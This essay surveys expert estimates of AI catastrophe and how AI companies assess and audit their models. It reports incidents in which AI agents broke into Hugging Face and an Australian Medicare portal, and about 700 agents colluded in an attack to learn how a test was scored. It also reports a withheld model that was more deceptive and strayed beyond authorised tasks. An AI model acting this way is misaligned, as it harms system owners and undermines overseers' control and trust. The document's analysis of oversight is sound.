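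The two results are still hard to reconcile with a firm belief in the 5%. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation or lost jobs. A researcher who believed that figure and ranked dangers by expected deaths would name extinction. Some respondents may have had disempowerment in mind, which need not kill anyone, and others may worry most about harms that are already happening. But the UCL result is some evidence that the 5% many researchers write down has little influence on their everyday thinking about their field.

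AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4% and criticizes the team for being less open about how it chose whom to survey. AI Impacts has an interest in the comparison because it runs the rival survey, but a 4% response rate does leave a lot of room for bias in either direction.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, Grace's respondents had been divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The new survey's policy preferences can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because the majority combines people who would slow development with people who would stop it, and someone could want either because of lost jobs or concentrated power.

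### Why safety researchers are more worried

Different kinds of AI expert give very different answers about catastrophic risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (10%) replied. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a real danger, but news reports that quoted only one of these figures could give opposite impressions of the survey.

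Field also tested how well respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The people who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned, and Field suggests that safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts better.

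Ignorance may well explain some of the lack of concern, but worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety. Field's test favoured them because its concepts came from literature written by people who take the danger seriously. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could therefore use the same survey to argue that people are alarmed because they don't understand the technology, but the correlations do not establish either claim.

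Self-selection is at least as good an explanation. Industry professionals' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 1.6 for safety researchers. At most ten safety researchers took part, and most came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship to which Field also belonged. People who think AI is harmless rarely apply for such a fellowship, and people who think it could kill everyone may hesitate to build it. Many respondents could have formed their view of the danger before they became experts, as in Sjöberg's account of nuclear experts.

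The effect is plain when groups that assembled for different reasons answer similar questions. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in reducing existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely, so the median is not a forecast that everyone has a 25% chance of being killed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a slightly altered version of Grace's question and found a median of around 50% among attendees of a Harvard University event before it began. These attendees had no special claim to expertise but were interested enough to turn up.

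| Respondents | Date | How they came to answer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers | 2023 | Invited because they had published | 5% |
| Leaders in existential risk | February 2026 | Invited to a summit on the subject | 25% |
| Audience at Harvard | About two years after the 2023 survey | Chose to attend | About 50% |

AI became much more capable between the first survey and the other two, which may also have raised the later figures. Selection does not prove the worried groups wrong, because some people go into safety work after studying the arguments carefully and finding them convincing. But their agreement with one another adds little to the arguments that brought them together. People who publish AI papers are a selected group too, since some people who thought AI very dangerous will have avoided the field. Their median estimate of the risk may therefore be lower than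 that of equally knowledgeable people who never had to decide whether to work in AI.

Where AI researchers work seems to affect their views of risk less than it did among toxicologists. Karanam found that about the same share of researchers in industry and in universities worried about existential risk, and Field's survey found a small gap between the two groups. AI researchers are also not clearly calmer than the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) summarises a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which American AI experts were much more optimistic than the public about medicine, education and the economy. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the public gave fairly similar priority to the various risks. Researchers may differ from other people mainly in how much good they expect AI to do.

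### Catastrophes of different sizes

Some outcomes that these surveys count as catastrophes are not close to extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Assuming organisations and governments continued as they were, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

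These numbers are less startling given the broad definition of a catastrophe, which could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. A financial crash could therefore count without killing anyone. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in at least two of them. The estimates shouldn't be combined as if the 18 risks were independent. With a 10% chance of each, that would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, which the experts didn't say.

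The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel of AI experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts but are usually not specialists in the subject. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave it 70%, and the public 35%.

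Both the experts and the superforecasters gave it at most a one in four chance by 2031. That is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, whose experts gave almost as high a probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though the threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The Delphi experts may have been thinking mostly of intangible harms, or Saeri and colleagues may have recruited people who were more worried.

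The panel also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how quickly AI improved.

| AI progress by 2030 | Chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

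Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the figures for 2100 imply at least 16 million expected deaths if progress is slow and 80 million if it is rapid. In an earlier round, experts on average gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. If the risk in the remaining cases is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is about 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because it combines averages with medians, and a critic has questioned whether the answers to the scenario question can be read as probabilities, given its wording.

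### Do AI specialists overstate the risk?

The most direct comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and other sources of danger made forecasts, argued about them for months and revised them. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and good explanations. It published the results in 2023, and in 2025 it checked the short-term forecasts against events.

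| Forecast made in 2022 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times higher than superforecasters' estimate. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, so it was probably not a simple misunderstanding. Specialists in nuclear war and engineered pathogens also rated the risk of extinction from their own subject higher than superforecasters did.

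The tournament specialists' higher estimates look overstated, because superforecasters have a reputation for accuracy, have no career in AI safety to protect, and did not choose the subject because it frightened them. But most of the specialists study the danger rather than build AI systems, so any overstatement would be better evidence of how risk researchers judge their chosen subject than of how AI developers judge the products they sell.

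The later check makes the superforecasters' low estimates less reassuring. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, while the median specialist had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. The superforecasters were also less accurate than the specialists on other tests of AI's abilities. Across all the short-term questions, though, neither group was clearly more accurate, and a person's accuracy had little to do with how high they estimated the long-term risk to be.

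Experts have continued to underestimate progress in some areas. In an earlier survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that participants in a public survey for 2025, which the project later analysed with the research group Epoch AI, were about right on benchmarks, though they expected too little growth in AI companies' revenue and too much public interest in AI.

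A good record of forecasting AI progress is only partly relevant to forecasting extinction. The risk of extinction from superhuman AI is the chance that people build such AI multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if they do. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 put the first chance at 40% and the second at 1%, giving a risk of 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If the mathematics results then made this person certain that superhuman AI would arrive, the estimate would rise only to 1%. To reach the specialists' 3%, this person would also have to triple the second chance, which benchmark scores don't measure.

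The speed of progress could also affect that second number. Optimists and pessimists on the institute's 2026 panel agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, and the median expert thought it would make a catastrophe about five times as likely. Superforecasters who expected slow progress in 2022 therefore have two reasons to raise their estimates. How far they should raise them depends on whether developers can control very capable systems. Forecasters have no past cases to learn this from, so they would learn more from the behaviour of today's models than from another poll.

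## How do AI companies assess the dangers of their own models, and who checks?

Hundreds of Anthropic's employees have signed a warning that AI could advance beyond human control, yet the company publishes reports that find its models safe enough to release. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 and concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of them acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Less than a year later, Evan Hubinger, one of the report's two internal reviewers, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

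### "Low" now, over 10% within a decade

Hubinger's extinction estimate was mostly about AI that does not exist yet. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he also called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. The two views are consistent. For example, if AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone this year, and that chance doubled every year as models improved, the yearly chance would reach about 1 in 10 after ten years.

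| Year | Chance of extinction in that year | Chance of extinction by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.31% |
| 10 | 5.12% | 9.9% |

Anyone who believed these numbers, which are not Hubinger's, could approve this year's models and still be frightened about the decade, because about half of the total risk comes in the final year.

Taken together, though, the two judgements suggest that Hubinger does not trust the industry's risk assessments to stop a dangerous model in time. If every company stopped building stronger models before the yearly risk passed 1 in 1,000, they would stop after year four in this example, and the risk over ten years would be about 0.6% instead of 10%. The risk can reach 10% only if assessors miss the danger or some company sees it and carries on. This fits Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan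 yet for aligning superintelligence.

"Low" is also a vague word for a risk of this kind. Even the first-year risk in the example, 1 in 10,000, is far above any limit Kent would have accepted for a particle collider. Axios points out that inside a laboratory, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody outside would accept those odds for a plane or a drug. Readers may misunderstand "very low" in the same way, because they can't tell whether it means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

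### From threshold to release

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, follow an international standard that divides risk assessment into identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. AI companies do this in roughly four steps:

1. The company sets thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm meant killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
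2. Staff, sometimes with outside testers, check whether the model has the abilities that the thresholds describe. They also look for signs of misalignment, such as deceiving people.
3. They write an argument that combines the test results with the company's safeguards and concludes how much risk remains.
4. Executives decide whether to release the model. Under the 2025 framework a group of OpenAI's own staff made a recommendation, the company's leaders accepted or rejected it, and the board could overrule them.

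According to its August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for the "High" level. It applied the safeguards for that level anyway, as a precaution, and released the model. Anthropic's pilot report addressed a harder question, whether its models might work against people on their own initiative. No single test can answer that, so the report's conclusion depended on its written argument.

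An AI company's report is closer to the collider physicists' safety papers, which outsiders could check only by examining the reasoning, than to a reactor study. Rasmussen's team could estimate a reactor's risk by multiplying the failure rates of pumps and valves. Koessler and Schuett thought that fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own for AI, because a catastrophe could arise from technical, economic and political causes acting together.

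Setting a threshold before testing the model is an improvement on Brookhaven, whose panel calculated a risk and then described it as comfortable. But the companies can move their thresholds. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since one company's restraint may achieve little if others go ahead, but it makes a company's limit depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

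Waiting until the release decision to assess a model's risks may also be too late, because a model can do harm while only its developer is using it. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included one that OpenAI had kept internal. In a survey of 51 experts that Koessler and Schuett cite, 94% thought companies should assess the risks before training a model.

### The launch that OpenAI called off

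OpenAI's assessments have stopped at least one launch. 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

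Calling off a launch, like a moratorium, is a sacrifice. The cancellation shows that bad test results can stop a release, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's standard is high enough or how narrowly earlier models met it. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to be careful, because another serious incident after the Hugging Face attack and a month of public warnings would have damaged the company badly. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

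The companies have also published evidence that their own models misbehave. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) adds that Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta disclosed an incident during testing. A company that only wanted to look safe would not have disclosed cases that nobody else had noticed.

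But most of OpenAI's cases dated from May or June, so the public learned of them months later. The people affected sometimes waited too. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is more worrying than the damage, because the owner of a breached system cannot check a company's account of the breach until they learn that it happened.

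### Doubts inside the companies

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned, then wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI learns by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures". He also argued that these failures are growing as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

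Trial and error is a reasonable way to make something safe, and it helped make airliners reliable. But it works only while people notice the failures and can recover from them. OpenAI cannot use a long series of small incidents to predict when the first unrecoverable one will come. Robinson wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, but the nuclear record suggests that their estimates would still be too optimistic.

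In August 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This was the OpenAI team most closely associated with such work, but other teams may have taken over its duties, so the closure alone doesn't show that OpenAI assesses its models less carefully.

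More recent doubts concern unreleased models. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

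This does not contradict the published reports, which mostly cover models that the companies have released. If the doubts keep dangerous models off the market, the process is working. But some of Mills's sources feared executives would put profits above safety, and several employees felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, had given a different impression in September, when he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate if worried executives still feel they have to compete. Mills's sources were anonymous and far too few to show what share of the staff agreed with them.

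OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model so it could improve security. It also said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If so, a risk report that a company writes only when it is ready to release a model leaves out much of what outsiders need to know.

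### What outsiders can see and stop

The table compares four outside checks on American AI companies.

| Outside check | Who pays | Access | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | METR, with about $400,000 of free model use from OpenAI | More than 1,000 records of agents' work, from dates that OpenAI chose | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Models that companies choose to share | None |
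| US government review before release | American taxpayers | Early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, if the company agrees | None |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The companies that hire them | No published minimum | None |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has examined the work of both Anthropic and OpenAI. It read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's 2025 report and agreed with its assessment of the risk. In August 2026, it published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how a test was scored.

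OpenAI decided which dates the researchers could investigate, and excluded the later compromise of its own systems, its own investigation and its planned remedies. METR could therefore say what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had responded well. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR was free to describe these terms, and stated that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

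METR took no payment, but it still had a stake because it needs companies to give it access. Its researchers admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again had affected judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. This unusual candour makes the findings easier to trust, but it also shows the problem with relying on companies' invitations. The US National Transportation Safety Board does not need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash or its approval to publish the findings. METR has asked for something closer to this. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

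Governments have also mostly depended on companies to offer access. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that allows companies to give national security agencies early access to their models for 30 days. The agencies cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier draft and did not want to endanger America's lead in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the leading government bodies for testing models, but Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Nairobi Law Monthly. The European Union has stronger formal powers. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to make a company restrict or withdraw a model, though only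 in the European market.

The newest check is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino, each company should have four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord created no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

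*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. They will each form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards are due, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the commitments requires them to publish their findings.

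The auditors will assess only whether a company's controls work as intended. This is useful, but the controls could all pass while the company's staff still expected the next generation of models to be catastrophic. An auditor who compares practice with written rules might also miss the kind of problem that Robinson described.

There is good evidence that it matters who pays an auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met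 the limit, and the factories polluted less.

The six AI companies could copy part of this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder, because no instrument can measure misalignment the way one can measure smoke. It may also be difficult to find auditors who understand the most advanced models and have never worked for the companies that build them. Physicists ended up staffing the collider safety panels because of the same difficulty.

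For now, the people with the clearest power to stop a release are inside the companies. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September, according to Axios. He is worried about the risks, and as a director he can press for a delay in a way that METR cannot, but he also has a duty to the company whose models he is judging.

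## Should outsiders believe AI researchers' warnings about misalignment and loss of control?

Few people who read that AI could escape human control can check the claim themselves. They have to decide whom to believe, and well-qualified people disagree. Plato raised a version of this problem when he asked how anyone who isn't a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Philosophers have since suggested some checks that require no knowledge of machine learning.

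### How a layperson can judge experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what a layperson could go on when two specialists contradict each other. He listed five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their competence, including their degrees and posts
4. interests and biases that might distort their judgement
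5. their past record of being right

Laypeople can sometimes judge an argument directly, but more often its premises are too technical and they can only judge how the experts debate it. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than an opponent who doesn't, although a practised debater can give the same impression.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, because laypeople can often check a prediction afterward that they couldn't have made themselves. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. No expert has a track record of this kind on human extinction.

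Experts' interests are often easy to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because experts' agreement with each other is then no longer a check. For example, a field competing for funds might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders.

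Experts can also agree for bad reasons. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* gives the example of stomach ulcers, which scientists blamed on excess acid for about 30 years after the mid-1950s, although bacteria were responsible. A prominent scientist appeared to have refuted the bacterial theory, accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies could earn more from antacids that patients took for years than from one course of antibiotics. These largely unrelated influences all favoured the acid theory.

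Miller argues that an expert consensus probably reflects knowledge when it meets three conditions. The experts must mean the same thing by their main terms and share standards of evidence. Different kinds of evidence must appear to support the conclusion, with nobody ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Finally, the experts must be socially diverse. In Miller's hypothetical example, many kinds of study agree that passive smoking is harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have supported all of them. The studies would look just as convincing as before, but knowledge would no longer be the best explanation of why they agree.

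*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should stop trying to solve Goldman's problem of how a novice can decide which expert to trust. The problem may well have no solution when two equally qualified experts disagree and have similar interests. But governments have to decide what to do about AI, so even a rough check of experts' credibility is useful.

### A panel that hid its disagreements

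In the 1950s, when nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world, the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of geneticists how much radiation people could safely receive. The panel published an agreed position in 1956, but *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty 2006) found that its members had disagreed much more than they let the public know. According to *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (Dellsén), they withheld their disagreements about how to calculate the results and how uncertain those results were.

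According to Miller, Beatty found that the geneticists had two motives. They feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if geneticists looked divided, and they believed the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. The first motive is a clear example of what Gieryn called boundary-work. Another passage by Beatty, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, suggests that experts without a good record may need to hide their disagreements to gain the public's confidence, while those with one can disagree openly. AI researchers have no record on catastrophes, so they face the same temptation to hide disagreement.

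In *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling*, Calabrese makes the harsher accusation that panel members falsified the research record. He writes that they separately estimated how many children in future generations radiation would harm, then withheld the results because the estimates differed so wildly. In another paper, he accuses some members of exaggerating the risks to promote their science. Adams (2014) reproduces that paper's abstract in *Motives for pushing a no-threshold dose radiation risk model (LNT) in 1955-56*, on the American Nuclear Society's website.

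Calabrese's critics can point to possible conflicts of interest too. The ExxonMobil Foundation has paid for some of his other research on radiation and chemical doses, though he says it did not pay for the paper on the withheld estimates. The nuclear industry would also benefit if radiation were considered less dangerous. Part of the disagreement has a less sinister explanation. In *Of Epistemes and Insects*, the geneticist James Crow recalls that the panel argued about whether Darwinian fitness was a sensible measure of human welfare, then found a compromise both sides could sign.

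Readers of a joint statement on AI should ask what its signatories disagree about. Beatty points out in *Consensus* that in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "consensus" means only that nobody openly objected, which leaves the members' own opinions unstated. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 also left its signatories' own opinions unstated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, reported that experts disagreed about loss of control.

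Admitting disagreement can make experts more credible. Dellsén argues that people who agree too easily will tend to agree about everything, so a group that argues openly about some questions deserves more trust on those it has settled. Suppose careful groups disagree about a hard question 80% of the time and careless groups only 40% of the time. An observer who sees a group disagree should double the odds that it is careful. This inference holds only if the settled and disputed questions belong to the same field, as they do in AI. AI researchers' public dispute about extinction is therefore a reason to trust them more when they agree that their control over current systems is imperfect.

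### Do the warnings serve the people who give them?

A company that warns that its product could overpower humanity is also advertising how powerful the product is. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts sellers' claims about a technology's power and turns them into warnings. He was writing mainly about academics and journalists, some of whom assumed that social media companies could control people's behaviour as well as the companies told advertisers they could. Critics and sellers both benefit from the exaggeration, and AI companies sometimes make the criticism themselves.

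Warnings can also lead to rules that favour large companies. If a licence to train AI models cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily pay it, but one with $20 million would have to close. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect whichever company was ahead.

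This argument doesn't require anyone to lie. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both wanted American states to ban Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists sincerely believed drinking was wrong, while the bootleggers gained customers when the shops were shut. Worried AI researchers could likewise be sincere and still serve their employers' commercial interests. The warnings also help attract money for safety research.

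AI ethics researchers add that the warnings distract people from harms that are already happening. The pause letter of March 2023 cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds and ignored present harms such as the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulators to hold the companies responsible for what they build. Talking about what an AI system "wants" can shift blame to the system from the company that built it.

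All these motives are plausible, but some of the resulting claims can be tested. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or other immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that the warnings distract the public. It doesn't show whether they distract legislators, who don't have time to deal with every problem.

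Opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta to a 2024 California bill counts against the idea that AI companies warn of catastrophe mainly to attract regulation. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. Most small companies would have been exempt, so it was close to what large companies supposedly wanted. The three companies may have hoped for a different law that they could shape more easily. Anthropic said after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

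Some warnings from AI developers look less sincere when compared with their companies' positions on regulation. Sam Altman signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, but his company, OpenAI, opposed a fairly modest safety bill the following year. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, in most cases against their employers' position. Their support is better evidence of real concern because they were asking for rules that would bind their own work.

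Some researchers have made larger sacrifices. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares without such a promise. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. *'They're playing with our lives'* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left the industry altogether. He had been at Anthropic only a short time, so he may have given up less than a longer-serving colleague would have. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that others had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon did.

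University researchers usually own no shares in the leading companies, so they don't profit when a warning makes AI look powerful. They may gain attention or grants, but sceptics can gain these too.

These sacrifices make it hard to believe that the warnings are only marketing, but they are much weaker evidence that the warnings are correct, because sincere people can be wrong. The biologists who stopped their own experiments in 1974 also made a sacrifice, and they overestimated the danger.

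People who dismiss the danger have stakes too. Yann LeCun worked for Meta when he was mocking predictions of doom, and he has since founded an AI company. Nvidia's chief executive, who opposes restrictions on open-weight models, sells the chips that run them. Stakes can also be emotional. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "motivated reasoning". Converts sometimes judge their former selves too harshly, but this is a rare admission by a scientist of the kind of understatement that critics suspect in other fields.

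Since Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, its staff have had more money at stake when they speak about AI risk. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of shares and thinks that a pause in AI development would cut the price by 40%. This employee would expect to lose $2 million from a pause. If Anthropic's staff continue to call for one, their warnings will be more credible than before, but any reassurances they give will be less credible. However, a warning could also raise the share price if it makes Anthropic's models sound impressive or leads to rules that only Anthropic can meet. Outsiders should therefore consider what the person giving a warning asks for.

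Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges existential risks from AI, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. This is little evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, because a company that sells shares can be sued for leaving out an important risk but is rarely sued for listing one that never materialises.

### Many signatures, few arguments

When hundreds of experts sign a warning, it is tempting to treat each signature as another piece of evidence. Goldman shows why this can be a mistake. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers are no more convincing than the guru alone. The same is true of a rumour that a thousand people repeat. A second expert's agreement adds something only if

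P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

So the second expert must be at least somewhat able to notice when the first is wrong.

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that loss of control is a serious danger. Any expert who examines the question separately would warn of the danger 60% of the time if it is serious, and 30% of the time if it isn't. One warning therefore doubles the odds that the danger is serious. In each row of the table, everyone the outsider asks gives a warning.

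| Who gives the warning | Odds of serious danger multiply by | Outsider's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2 | 18% |
| Ten experts who judge separately | 1,024 | 99% |
| Ten experts, nine of whom copy the other | 2 | 18% |
| Ten experts, nine of whom check the other's argument and agree | 5.8 | 39% |
| 1,000 experts in three circles, each of which repeats one argument | 8 | 47% |

In the fourth row, each of the nine would agree 90% of the time if the danger is serious and 80% of the time if it isn't. Because they sometimes notice a bad argument, their agreement adds some evidence, but much less than if they had started from scratch. A thousand people in three circles count as only three separate judgements, and are far weaker evidence than ten people who have worked independently.

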